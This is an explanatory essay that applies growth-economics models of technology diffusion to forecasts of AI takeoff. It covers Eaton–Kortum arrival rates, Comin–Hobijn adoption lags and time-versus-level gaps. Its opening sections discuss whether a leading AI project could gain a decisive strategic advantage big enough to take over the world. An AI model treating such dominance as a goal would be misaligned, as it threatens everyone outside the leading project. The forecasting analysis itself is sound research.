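# Technology diffusion models from growth economics as templates for AI takeoff forecasts

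## What diffusion models measure and why AI forecasts need one

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology from the people who first have it to everyone else. Economists who study long-run growth model it because most countries invent little of the technology they use. *International Technology Diffusion* (Keller, 2004), a survey of the field, reports that most countries owe the bulk of their productivity growth to technology from abroad. A diffusion model is a rule for how long foreign technology takes to arrive and how much of it arrives. AI forecasters need a similar rule to estimate how fast others would follow if one developer or country pulled ahead, and whether the lead would grow or shrink in the meantime.

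How quickly followers can copy the leader matters most for takeoff, the period in which AI capability rises from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes a hard takeoff as swift and radical and a soft takeoff as slower and more incremental. Several developers or countries will probably go through takeoff more or less together if followers can copy the leader within weeks, but one may go through it alone if copying takes years.

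The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the extreme case is decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let whoever holds it take over the world. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project could gain such a lead even in a soft takeoff. Many people think this unlikely because trade, imitation and theft would keep several projects close to the front. But if research ran ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up only a little, since they would still depend on people in companies and governments. A leader could then get far ahead before its secrets got out. He was not particularly confident about the leak rate and hoped someone would study it properly.

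That missing number also matters in other work. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two rival blocs and found that an early lead can fade or compound, depending partly on how readily technology diffuses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* raises the possibility that AI systems able to improve AI would widen the gap until middling powers could never close it.

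Economists have measured how fast technology spreads, but their numbers seem useless for AI at first. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind the best American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025.

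But part of that contrast comes from timing different events. Comin and Hobijn estimated the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Adoption doesn't require the ability to make the technology, and a country can use telephones for half a century without making one. The gap between AI developers is closer to a replication lag, the time a rival developer takes to build something as capable as the leader's product.

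We also can't infer much from arrival about how many people end up with a telephone. Usage intensity is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to the leading countries. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* graphs landline calls relative to national output in six countries, including the United States, Japan, Malawi and Burkina Faso. The curves look like copies of one curve, shifted horizontally and vertically. Horizontal shifts correspond to later arrival and downward shifts to lower use.

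### Leaders, followers and the problem of measuring technology

The technology frontier is the best technology in use anywhere at a given time. The leader is at the frontier and the followers are behind it. If one bakery in a town has worked out a better way of making bread than the others, its method is the frontier. When a second bakery copies the method, that bakery improves but the frontier doesn't move. The frontier moves only when a bakery starts using a method better than any already in use.

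To say how far behind a follower is, one has to measure a method, and methods have no weight or length. Economists mostly fall back on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In its simplest version, output *Y* depends on capital *K* and labour *L* through

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital counts relative to labour, and *A* is TFP. If two bakeries have identical ovens and identical staff, and one turns out 1,200 loaves a day against the other's 1,000, the first has 1.2 times the TFP of the second, whatever α happens to be.

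*A* is a residual, so it includes everything the capital and labour figures leave out, not just technology. Statisticians usually see a bakery's revenue but not how many loaves it sells, so a bakery that charges more can look like one with better technology. Keller cites work showing that high productivity and high mark-ups are commonly confused in real data.

The alternatives also have flaws. Research spending is a noisy measure because the same amount can produce a breakthrough one year and nothing the next. The standard international statistics also count mainly what firms spend on inventing and largely miss what they spend on imitating, which makes them less useful for studying followers. Patent data go back further and cover more countries, but a few patents account for most of the value, and firms leave many innovations unpatented.

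Nobody has direct data on the flow of knowledge. A citation from one patent to another suggests that the citing inventor learned something from the cited one, but it doesn't show how much the learning cost. So economists generally look at productivity, patents or usage across countries and estimate what speed of diffusion would produce the pattern.

AI forecasters start from benchmark scores, which measure capability more directly than total factor productivity (TFP) does. But a higher score doesn't translate into a known percentage gain in productivity, so anyone who puts benchmark gaps into an equation written for TFP has to supply the conversion.

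### Random arrival

The simplest way to model the wait between invention and copying is to make it random. In the framework Keller sets out, based on work by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum, each new technology takes a random time to reach another country and adds nothing to that country's output until it arrives.

The wait depends on one parameter, the arrival rate ε, which is roughly the yearly chance that an idea from one place reaches another. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. In the basic version it is constant, so an idea that has stayed secret for nine years is as likely to get out in the coming year as one invented yesterday. In the bakery example, there is the same small chance every day that an employee leaves for a competitor and takes the method along.

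With a constant hazard ε, the probability that an idea has not arrived after *t* years is e^(−εt), and the mean diffusion lag is 1/ε. If ε = 0.1, the mean lag is ten years, but arrival times vary widely. Half the ideas arrive within about seven years, while 37% have not arrived after ten years and 14% after twenty.

Calling ε a "yearly chance" is imprecise for fast-moving fields, because ε is a rate and can be larger than one. A mean lag of three months corresponds to ε = 4 per year, which gives a 98% probability of arrival within a year.

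The spread in lags could matter a good deal in a takeoff forecast. With a mean lag of six months, about one idea in seven would still belong only to the leader after a year. If that idea were the important one, the mean lag would be a poor guide to who was ahead.

The constant hazard is also open to doubt. It fits leaks and chance conversations reasonably well but deliberate replication less well. A rival who has worked on a problem for a year is usually closer to solving it than one who started this morning, so the hazard should rise with time. Keller points out that assumptions like the exponential lag are very difficult to test within the model that uses them. Any published estimate of ε therefore depends on the assumption that waiting times are exponential.

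### Gaps in time and gaps in level

We can measure how far a follower is behind the leader in time or in level, and the two gaps can move in opposite directions. The time gap is how long ago the leader had the level of technology the follower has now. The level gap is how much better the leader's technology is today.

The frontier growth rate, *g*, converts one into the other. It is the proportional yearly growth of the leader's stock of ideas. If *g* is steady and the follower is *T* years behind, the leader's stock is e^(gT) times the follower's, or, in logarithms,

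gap in level = g × T

Sytsma writes the gaps between leader and follower as log differences. With growth of 2% a year, the leader is about 22% ahead of a follower ten years behind. If the leader's stock doubles every year (*g* ≈ 0.69), the leader is 41% ahead of a follower six months behind. So a lag of months instead of decades doesn't imply a small disadvantage.

In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of his 2019 argument because he had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in clock time. He illustrated the difference with two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them keeps growing, but the second car remains three seconds behind.

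If a strong wind pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of the lead car's acceleration, the distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically because both cars soon cover that distance in much less time. The wind represents public research, which every project can use. A three-year lead would therefore be very hard to keep through a takeoff in which the leader contributed only a small part of the general progress. Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage.

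A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo allowed that it might. If so, a shrinking lead in time is less reassuring, because the lead in ideas hasn't shrunk.

### Why copying takes time at all

A long lag in the spread of a technology is odd, because one might expect a new technology to reach everyone almost at once. Technology is non-rival, meaning that one person's use does not use it up. Only one bakery at a time can bake in a given oven, but every bakery in the world can follow the same recipe, and each additional user costs almost nothing. Some of an invention's benefits also go to people who did not pay for it. For example, a competitor who studies a new product carefully may develop a rival product sooner, a benefit that economists call a knowledge spillover. Keller observes that a technology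 may fit into a few bytes and travel over the internet to practically any country.

Some of the delay is deliberate, because whoever paid for the research has no reason to give it away. They may spend more money to keep it secret, or patent it, which makes it public but stops others from using it. Other delays happen even when nobody objects to the copying, because a technology often needs skills that the follower doesn't yet have and must spend money to build.

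A technology also includes knowledge that nobody has written down, which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit. Someone absorbed in solving a problem often cannot define exactly what she is doing, so she cannot put it in a manual. In Polanyi's view, such knowledge passes only "by example from master to apprentice". It is much easier to write an oven temperature in a recipe than to describe how the dough should feel.

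Keller's best evidence comes from the economist David Teece, who studied multinational companies transferring technology to their own subsidiaries. The companies weren't hiding anything from their subsidiaries, but the transfer still made up a considerable part of each project's cost. So publishing a method does not by itself eliminate the lag. The remaining lag depends on how much of the method is tacit and on whether people who already know it move to the follower or at least talk with it.

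A follower can get around some of this by buying the result. A firm obtains embodied technology by acquiring a physical good that contains it, such as an AI chip. Disembodied technology spreads as knowledge, such as a method for training AI models. Keller regards the purchase of goods as the weaker form of diffusion, because the buyer gets what the technology produced and not the ability to produce it. But he suggests that firms could first use the foreign good, gradually learn the technology behind it, then imitate it and eventually innovate themselves.

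Tacit knowledge also tends to keep technology local, since moving people costs more than moving documents. In 2004, Keller saw no indication that a global pool of technology existed yet, despite the worldwide reach of computer programs. Global diffusion of knowledge favours convergence between rich and poor countries, while local diffusion tends to widen the gap. Even global diffusion doesn't guarantee that a follower catches up. In some growth models it makes productivity levels converge, but in others it equalises only the growth rates, so the follower grows as fast as the leader but never reaches its level.

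## How ideas cross borders in the Eaton–Kortum model

Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum built random arrival into a model of the whole world economy, in which all countries end up growing at the same rate but some are permanently less productive than others. In *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (1994), they fitted the model to five rich countries and estimated the arrival rate ε for every pair. Some of the estimates are hard to believe. One implies that an American idea takes more than 300 years on average to reach Japan.

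### From research to productivity

Every country in the model makes its output from the same fixed list of inputs, and countries differ in how good those inputs are. Researchers come up with ideas for better ones. A country *i* with *L_i* workers, *R_i* of them in research, produces new ideas at the yearly rate

E_i = a_i · R_i^β · L_i^(1−β)

where *a_i* is the productivity of its researchers. The exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much extra researchers add. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers gives less than twice as many ideas, because the most talented people go into research first.

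Each idea improves one input, picked at random, and its quality *Q* is also a matter of luck. Quality follows a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are low and a few are enormous:

Pr(Q > q) = q^(−θ), for q ≥ 1

In the model, an idea has the same quality in every country, but ideas differ widely in quality. With Eaton and Kortum's fitted value of θ = 1.6, about one idea in 40 has a quality above 10, and about one in 1,600 has a quality above 100. This spread helps explain why inventors patent some inventions in more countries than others. Eaton and Kortum cite a finding that inventors who patented at all sought protection in just one country for 72% of their inventions, and in three or more for 18%.

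An idea invented in country *i* reaches country *n* after a random wait with constant hazard ε_ni, so the mean lag is 1/ε_ni. Each direction has its own rate, so Japanese ideas may reach the United States faster than American ideas reach Japan. Ideas also take time to spread within their home country, at rate ε_ii.

Firms in country *n* adopt an idea that reaches them only if it is better than what they already have for that input. They reject some ideas because they were never good enough, and others because they are out of date by the time they arrive.

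Let μ_n be the stock of ideas that have reached country *n* so far, whether or not anyone there uses them. Leaving out a constant for the number of inputs, it grows by

dμ_n/dt = Σ_i ∫ ε_ni · e^(−ε_ni(t−s)) · E_i(s) ds

where the integral runs over all past years *s* up to the present, *t*. Country *i* came up with E_i(s) ideas in year *s*. A fraction e^(−ε_ni(t−s)) of them have still not reached country *n*, and those arrive at the rate ε_ni. Adding up over all past years and all source countries gives the total inflow.

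Productivity growth equals the number of ideas arriving, times the chance that an arriving idea is an improvement, times the average size of the improvement. Once the stock of ideas, μ_n, is large, the chance is 1/μ_n. The average size, in logarithms, is 1/θ. So productivity grows at 1/θ times the growth rate of the stock, and its level is proportional to μ_n^(1/θ).

The 1/μ_n term lets followers catch up. With θ = 1.6, a country with half the leader's productivity has a third of the leader's stock of ideas, and an idea that arrives there is three times as likely to be worth adopting as in the leading country. This is a form of the advantage of backwardness, which Nelson and Phelps modeled more simply in 1966.

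### One growth rate and many levels

If ideas start to reach a country more slowly, its growth drops and it falls behind. But as it falls further behind, a larger share of the ideas that arrive are better than what it has, so its growth eventually returns to the common rate. It doesn't regain the ground it lost in the productivity ranking.

In this steady state every country's stock of ideas grows at the same rate *g*, and so does every country's output of new ideas. The integral then simplifies to E_i · ε_ni/(ε_ni + g), which gives

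g = Σ_i [ε_ni/(ε_ni + g)] · E_i/μ_n

for every country *n*. If a country has low arrival rates, its weights ε/(ε+g) are low, and the equation can hold only if its stock μ_n is low too.

The weight is the share of all the ideas country *i* has ever produced that have reached country *n*. When ε equals *g*, that share is one half. With a mean lag of ten years (ε = 0.1), country *n* has 91% of country *i*'s ideas if the stock of ideas grows by 1% a year, but only 13% if the stock doubles every year. The share depends on the ratio ε/g, so anyone who applies a value of ε from one field to another has to check that ratio.

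Eaton and Kortum (1995) showed in *Engines of Growth* that countries grow at the same rate only if there are enough links between them, either direct or through third countries. A group of countries might take in no ideas from outside while its own ideas spread to the rest of the world. If the group would grow faster alone than the rest of the world would, it raises the others' growth to its own rate, but if it would grow more slowly, it falls further behind them forever.

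The steady state also depends on an assumption about researchers' productivity, *a_i*. In the version that Eaton and Kortum fitted, this productivity rises in proportion to the stock of ideas in the researchers' country, so a constant number of researchers keeps ideas growing at a constant rate. If research effort grew for ever, the growth rate would rise without limit. The 1995 paper also has a version with constant researcher productivity, in which ideas grow in the long run only as fast as the workforce. The choice between the versions makes little difference when research staffs grow slowly but a large one in a takeoff.

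### Inferring arrival from patents

Eaton and Kortum had no data on when ideas reached each country, so they inferred the rates of diffusion from where inventors applied for patents. In the model, a patent lowers the yearly chance that somebody imitates the invention. When an inventor applies, she knows how good her idea is, but not how good each country's existing technology is. She applies abroad if the expected benefit is more than the cost. The benefit is greater if the idea is good, the market is large and the idea will arrive soon. So if Japanese inventors apply for more American patents than fees and market size can explain, the estimated rate of diffusion from Japan to the United States is higher.

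The five countries were France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which together employed over 80% of the world's research scientists and engineers. Eaton and Kortum treated 1988 as a steady state and tried to match 35 numbers: one growth rate for manufacturing output per hour, four productivity levels relative to the United States, the number of business researchers in each country, and 25 counts of patent applications, one for each combination of the inventor's country and the country where the application was filed. They took as given the size of the workforces, the cost of patenting and an interest rate of 7%. They also divided Japan's domestic applications by 4.9, because patents that Japan granted to foreigners contained on average 4.9 times as many claims as those it granted to Japanese inventors.

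They had 17 parameters to adjust, and ten of these set the diffusion rates. There are 25 rates, so they made each one a product:

ε_ni = r_n · s_i · D

Here r_n is how readily country *n* takes in ideas, with the United States set at 1, and s_i is how readily ideas leave country *i*. The multiplier *D* is 1 between countries and has a fitted value of 9.77 within them, so other things equal, an idea spreads almost ten times as fast at home as abroad.

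For ideas from Japan, s is 0.020, so the rate from Japan to the United States is 0.020 and the mean lag is 50 years. For American ideas s is only 0.0030. Multiplying by 9.77 gives a rate of about 0.029 within the United States, or 34 years. Multiplying instead by Japan's r of 0.87 gives a rate of about 0.0026 from the United States to Japan, or roughly 380 years. Doing the same for every pair gives these mean lags in years:

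| To ↓ / From → | Germany | France | UK | Japan | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.6 | 78 | 18 | 29 | 193 |
| France | 20 | 10 | 23 | 37 | 249 |
| UK | 47 | 237 | 6 | 88 | 585 |
| Japan | 31 | 155 | 36 | 6 | 383 |
| US | 27 | 135 | 31 | 50 | 34 |

The fitted model closely matches growth (3.6% a year against 3.5% in the data) and comes within 10% of the number of research staff in every country. It does worse on patents, which are meant to show how fast ideas arrive. Japanese inventors made about 30,000 applications in the United States, but the model predicts only 12,000.

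### Fitted rates and real delays

The 380-year figure for American ideas reaching Japan comes from fitting the model's equations to a set of totals for 1988, not from timing individual ideas. There are several reasons not to read it as a delay.

One reason the average lag is so long is the shape of the exponential distribution. At a rate of 0.0026 per year, about 7.5% of American ideas reach Japan within 30 years. That may be roughly right, and most of the rest may never reach Japan because nobody there has any use for them. But the model assumes that every idea eventually reaches every country, so if few arrive in the first decades, the average lag must be centuries.

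In *European Technology Policy*, a study of 21 countries, Eaton, Gutierrez and Kortum (1998) instead define ε as the fraction of country *i*'s ideas that country *n* ever uses. It depends on the distance between the two countries, their trade, the schooling of the population in *n*, and whether *i* and *n* are the same country. Under this definition, 1/ε is no longer a lag, so interpreting it as a number of years would be meaningless.

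The last row of the table of lags is also very odd. British ideas reach the United States in 31 years and German ones in 27, but American ideas take 34 years to spread within the United States. This probably reflects the low estimate of β, 0.012, more than American secrecy or slowness. At that value, doubling the number of researchers raises the output of ideas by less than 1%, so a country's output depends almost entirely on its workforce and the ideas it already has. The United States had 120 million workers to Germany's 29 million, so the model gives it nearly five times as many new ideas. But American productivity was only about a fifth higher than German productivity. To match that small gap, American ideas have to spread slowly in the model, because the diffusion rates are the only country-specific terms in the 1994 version that can offset the larger number of ideas.

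The 1998 study let research productivity differ by country, and this time the United States ranked second lowest, above Portugal. It seems hard to tell from these data whether a country has few ideas per researcher or its ideas travel slowly.

A low β also implies, which is hard to believe, that losing most researchers would barely slow growth. When Eaton and Kortum removed all patent protection from the 1994 model, the number of researchers in the five countries fell from 955,000 to 166,000, but growth fell only from 3.56% to 3.52%. The 1998 estimate of β, 0.19, is less extreme but still implies that returns to research effort diminish quickly.

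Eaton and Kortum were cautious about their estimates because they had little data from few countries. They argued that the long lags were consistent with detailed studies of individual products, but noted that the rate in those studies measures how fast a product's market approaches its full size, while ε measures how long it takes for an idea to reach a country.

Keller's broader complaint is that a reader can't tell which data or assumptions produce the results. He cites Giovanni Peri, who estimated diffusion in a similar model without imposing the whole structure and found that the resulting technology stocks had no significant effect on productivity. If Peri is right, the link between arriving ideas and productivity may come more from the equations than from the evidence. Keller also notes that ε could partly reflect spending. In the model, a follower waits and then gets the idea free,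 but a long fitted lag might reflect what the follower has to spend to learn it.

### How much growth comes from abroad

The rates seem more useful for calculating where each country's growth comes from. With *g* at about 5.7% a year, the weight ε/(ε+g) for ideas reaching the United States is 0.34 for American ideas, 0.39 for German ones and 0.26 for Japanese ones. German ideas have the highest weight, but Germany produces far fewer ideas than the United States. The United States gets 58% of its growth from its own research, 19% from Japan's, 14% from Germany's and the rest from Britain's and France's.

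Japan gets 65% of its growth from its own research, but the European countries get most of theirs from research abroad. The domestic share is 38% in Germany, 30% in the United Kingdom and 22% in France. France gains slightly more from German research than from its own. Japan contributes more than the United States to growth in all three European countries. Eaton and Kortum found this surprising, and the result follows directly from the suspiciously low rates for American ideas.

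Inventors, by contrast, make most of their money at home. American inventions earn 99% of their value there, and even German and British inventions earn 80%. An idea that takes decades to reach a foreign market is worth little there to its inventor, who discounts future income at 7% a year. So a country can depend heavily on foreign research while giving foreign researchers little incentive to do it.

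Eaton and Kortum then experimented with changing the diffusion rates. In one experiment, they almost cut the United States off from the other four countries by setting the rates in both directions to 0.0001, a mean lag of 10,000 years. World growth fell from 3.6% to 3.3%. The United States grew as fast as the others in the new steady state, but only after falling so far behind that they were 10 to 17 times as productive. In the other experiment, they gave foreign ideas the same bonus of 9.77 as domestic ones. Growth rose to 6.2%, and Germany and France overtook the United States.

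We can't tell from a steady state alone how long an economy takes to reach it. In the 1995 paper, Eaton and Kortum cut the same links completely but ran the model for only the 40 years from 1950. By 1990, productivity was 29% lower in the United States and 23% lower in Germany than with the links in place, and the United States was still ahead of all the other countries. The collapse in the first experiment must therefore take far longer than 40 years, so even a correct steady state could be a poor guide to a contest that lasts a few years.

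The estimates also changed a lot when Eaton and Kortum revised the model. In *International Technology Diffusion: Theory and Measurement* (1999), they concluded that research done abroad is about two-thirds as potent as research done at home, and that the world is about two-thirds of the way from complete technological isolation to free trade in ideas. The United States and Japan together accounted for at least two-thirds of growth in each of the five countries, up from 47% in Germany and 41% in the United Kingdom in the 1994 estimates.

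According to Keller, the domestic share of growth in the 1999 version was between 11% and 16% in Germany, France and the United Kingdom, around 35% in Japan and about 60% in the United States. Only the American figure is close to that in the 1994 version. The Japanese share fell by nearly half and the German share by more than half, although both versions covered the same countries and used data from around 1988.

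A rough calculation suggests that this shortens the lags. Suppose that "potency" is the weight ε/(ε+g) and that ideas spread at home immediately. A weight of two-thirds then requires ε to be twice *g*. If *g* is still 5.7% a year, the mean lag between countries is about nine years, compared with 18 to almost 600 years in the 1994 estimates. The broad finding that countries rely heavily on each other's research held up after the revision, but the estimated lag for any particular pair of countries deserves little confidence.

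### The postwar catch-up

The simulation of 1950 to 1990 in *Engines of Growth* is a harder test, because Eaton and Kortum used the diffusion rates from the 1988 data to see whether they could also account for the previous four decades. In 1950, American manufacturing workers produced about two and a half times as much per hour as German workers and nearly eight times as much as Japanese workers. Over the next 40 years productivity grew by 7.4% a year in Japan, 4.9% in France, 4.5% in Germany, 4.1% in the United Kingdom and 2.6% in the United States.

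Eaton and Kortum used the ratio of capital to output to test a rival explanation, that the followers grew by rebuilding factories destroyed in the war. If all the countries had shared the same technology and differed only in capital, America's ratio in 1950 should have been more than six times Germany's and more than 60 times Japan's. The actual ratios were close together. In 1955, the first year with Japanese figures, Japan's was almost identical to America's.

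So the authors looked to ideas that the followers hadn't yet picked up. Let η_ni be the pool of ideas from country *i* that have not reached country *n*. New research fills the pool and diffusion drains it:

dη_ni/dt = E_i − ε_ni · η_ni

Nobody knows how large these pools were in 1950. Eaton and Kortum gave them the relative sizes they would have had in a steady state, then multiplied them all by one number, chosen to fit productivity as well as possible. The resulting pool of American ideas that had not reached Japan was about 46 times as large as Japan's entire stock of ideas from everywhere, compared with about twice as large in the steady state. The United States started with pools close to their steady-state size.

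Large pools are plausible for two reasons. American mass-production methods were already ahead before the war, which then interrupted their spread. The war also produced technology that nobody had yet put to civilian use, such as radar and silicones in the United States, jet engines in England and magnetic recording in Germany.

With these pools, growth in the simulation is fast in Japan, Germany and France and then slows. Japan's simulated growth is 10.1% a year from 1950 to 1970 and 4.0% in the 1980s, compared with 9.0% and 5.1% in the data. Growth slows because the pools shrink relative to the stock of ideas and because, as a country gets more productive, fewer of the ideas that reach it are improvements. American growth stays between 2.7% and 3.0% throughout. By 1990, the largest error in any country's productivity level is 14%, for France.

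This is a respectable result for a model with one new free parameter. But that parameter was chosen to fit the same growth that it explains, and the 1990 levels are close to the 1988 levels that the rates already had to match. The long averages also hide the size of Japan's first-year inflow. Multiplying the 1950 pools by the fitted rates makes that inflow about 1.4 times Japan's entire existing stock of ideas. About half of it is Japan's own backlog, because the huge American pool drains at only 0.26% a year. Japan's growth in the simulation is therefore quite different from the account in which it grew rich on American know-how.

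It also misses the British revival. British manufacturing productivity grew by 5.8% a year in the 1980s, the fastest of the five countries, but the simulation gives 3.1%. The diffusion rates are constant, so if British firms became quicker at adopting foreign ideas in that decade, the model cannot show it. The same limitation would apply to any country or company that changes how hard it tries to learn from others.

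### Trade and sectors in later models

In *A Rising Tide Raises All Ships*, Eaton and Kortum (1996) built a model in which countries trade goods but ideas don't spread, to see whether imports alone could explain how countries benefit from foreign inventions. The model explained differences in productivity levels fairly well, since a country that imports the goods it makes badly looks more productive in the goods it still makes. But it couldn't explain why countries that did much less research grew about as fast as the United States, which Eaton and Kortum took as evidence that ideas were spreading too.

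In all these early versions, the diffusion rates come from outside the model. Buera and Oberfield make learning depend on trade: producers combine their own new ideas with insights from others, including the foreign producers who sell in their market. Opening a country to better foreign sellers raises the quality of what its producers learn, so the speed of catching up changes with trade policy. Cai, Li and Santacreu add separate industries that learn from one another at different speeds, which they set using patent citations between industries. In their model, faster diffusion also moves research and production between countries and industries, which itself affects total innovation and growth.

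## How long countries take to start using a new technology

Eaton and Kortum inferred the spread of ideas from patent applications. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used more direct evidence of how much of each technology countries use, such as tonnes of shipping, numbers of cars and kilowatt-hours of electricity. Their figures come from the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset (CHAT), which they introduced in 2004. In some countries the figures begin long after the technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn had to infer the starting date from a later part of the usage curve.

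Earlier researchers mostly tracked the share of potential users who had adopted a technology. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches showed that hybrid corn spread through the American Midwest along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the last farmers switched. Calculating these shares requires data on individual farms or firms, which researchers have for few technologies and few countries. National totals are easier to find, but they also grow when existing users do more with the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that these totals don't follow an S-curve.

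### Finding the start of a curve

In Comin and Hobijn's model, a technology is a long series of production methods. Steam shipping, for example, includes every improved design since the first steamboat. One more method greatly improves what a country can do with the technology when it has adopted only a few, but adds very little when it has adopted hundreds. So use of the technology grows fast just after it arrives and then slows in a predictable way.

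The equation they estimate for each technology in each country is

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + error

where *m* is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year *t*, and *T* is the year it arrived. The adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention. The other terms account for everything else that makes one country's curve differ from another's:

- β₁ is a constant for each country and technology, which moves the whole curve up or down. It absorbs differences in units, prices and usage intensity.
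- *y* is the logarithm of national output, because bigger economies use more of everything.
- β₂t is a steady trend, the same in every country, for falling prices and rising quality.
- *y − l* is the logarithm of output per person and represents wages. High wages make the technology's products dearer, which reduces demand for them.
- β₃ is the same in every country. Comin and Hobijn set μ at 1.3 and α at 0.3 from other research.

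Only the term ln(t − T) contains the arrival date, T. Its contribution to growth in any year is proportional to 1/(t − T), so it is five times as large ten years after arrival as fifty years after. Growth in use therefore slows sharply soon after the technology arrives, and the curve is almost straight decades later, so the curve's shape indicates how long ago the technology arrived.

Comin and Hobijn first fitted the equation to the United States, because they trusted its data most and thought the model's assumptions suited its economy best. They then kept the U.S. estimates of β₂ and β₃ and estimated β₁ and *T* for each of the other countries.

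For steam and motor ships, this gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Japan's date is later than Argentina's because its curve is steeper. Japan also had more shipping, but that raises only its β₁ and does not affect the date.

In the model, firms delay because starting to use a method has a fixed cost, which is highest while the method is at the frontier. They wait until the frontier has advanced to some multiple of the method's level, and that multiple depends on the barriers to adoption in their country. If the multiple is 1.5, they wait about 41 years when the frontier improves by 1% a year and about four years when it improves by 10%. In Eaton and Kortum's model, by contrast, the arrival rate stays the same when the frontier speeds up. The two models therefore predict very different delays for a period of much faster growth,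 even if they fit the past equally well.

### Results for 15 technologies

Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. Most of the detail is in a 2008 draft of the paper, where the average is 47 years, the median is 35 and the standard deviation is 39. With that much variation, the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while PCs and the internet took less than 15 years.

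How long adoption takes depends more on the technology than on the country. In the draft, differences between technologies account for 54% of the variance in lags and differences between countries for 18%. Another 11% comes from the overlap between the two, because the data don't cover the same technologies in every country, and 17% is unexplained. The kind of technology is therefore a better starting point for estimating a lag than the country adopting it.

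These lags start at invention, so even the leading country has one. The average lag for cellphones is 15 years from the first call in 1973, but the estimated lag for the United States is ten, so other countries were about five years behind it on average. The difference is about three years for the internet and 52 for the telephone. For forecasting how far followers would be behind the leader in an AI takeoff, these differences are a better measure than the lags from invention, although they are still gaps in use and not in the ability to build the technology.

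On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers or postwar globalisation. Comin and Hobijn noted that the trend can't go on forever. The internet, which they date from 1983, had an average lag of eight years. If the trend had continued from there, the lag would have reached zero for a technology invented in about 2002.

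Slow adopters can also catch up. Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to start using technologies invented before 1950. They adopted later technologies about as quickly as the rich countries did, and their incomes grew by around 6% a year between 1960 and 1995.

Comin and Hobijn estimated how much of the income gap between rich and poor countries comes from late adoption, using a version of the rule that the gap equals the growth rate times the delay. Productivity in American business grew by 1.4% a year after the war, which in their model raises income per person by 2% a year. A country that adopts everything 35 years after the United States should then have about half of American income per person. Across 123 countries, adoption lags explained about a quarter of the actual differences in log income.

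They call this a minimum because many poor countries have no usable estimates for the oldest and slowest technologies, which makes those countries' average lags look too short. But the figure could be too high if some countries adopt early because they are already rich. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018) describes research on 23 developed countries in which income per person was one predictor of earlier adoption. Stokey suggests that labour-saving technology presumably arrives sooner where wages and skills are high. If so, part of that quarter reflects income's effect on adoption rather than the reverse.

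### The 2026 update

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They added electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network, and changed the procedure so that the common part of the curve no longer depends on the United States alone. They estimate the curve with the arrival dates held fixed, then the dates with the curve held fixed, and repeat until the results settle.

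The average lag is 41 years. It is not much lower than Comin and Hobijn's, partly because the longer list also includes old, slow technologies such as mechanised spindles, which took 117 years. The averages for individual technologies have a much wider range:

| Technology | Counted from | Countries with usable estimates | Average lag (years) | Range of the middle 80% (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
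| Telegraph | 1835 | 29 | 51 | 9 to 91 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| PCs | 1973 | 63 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 3G | 2001 | 43 | 7 | 2 to 10 |
| 4G | 2009 | 32 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

Technologies account for 44% of the variance and countries for 14%, similar to the earlier split. The unexplained share is larger, at 28%.

Lags have also fallen faster in developing countries, by 1.2% for each later year of invention, compared with 0.7% in advanced economies. Comin and Mestieri (2018) had already found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* that poor countries were closing the gap in lags. But among technologies invented after 1990, Fink and colleagues found that lags fell faster in advanced economies, by 7.0% for each later year of invention, compared with 5.4% in developing ones.

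Very little evidence supports that reversal. The only technologies after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G, and the figure for advanced economies comes from 12 observations. Its standard error is 3.5 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the two groups. Fink and colleagues had 15 usable estimates for these economies, but they ran the regression on the logarithm of the lag, which doesn't exist if the lag is zero or negative. The three missing observations are therefore probably the three fastest adoptions. Fink and colleagues advise caution, and it seems best to treat the reversal as unproven.

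### Testing the estimated dates

Comin and Hobijn kept 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs (65%), and Fink and colleagues kept 1,275 of 2,233 (57%). Both teams rejected estimates that were too imprecise or that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

Comin and Hobijn give three causes for the impossible dates. Some data are too noisy to show the curve. Some series begin so late that they cover only the flat part of the curve. And in some African countries, growth in use sped up over time instead of slowing down, after upheavals such as decolonisation or civil war.

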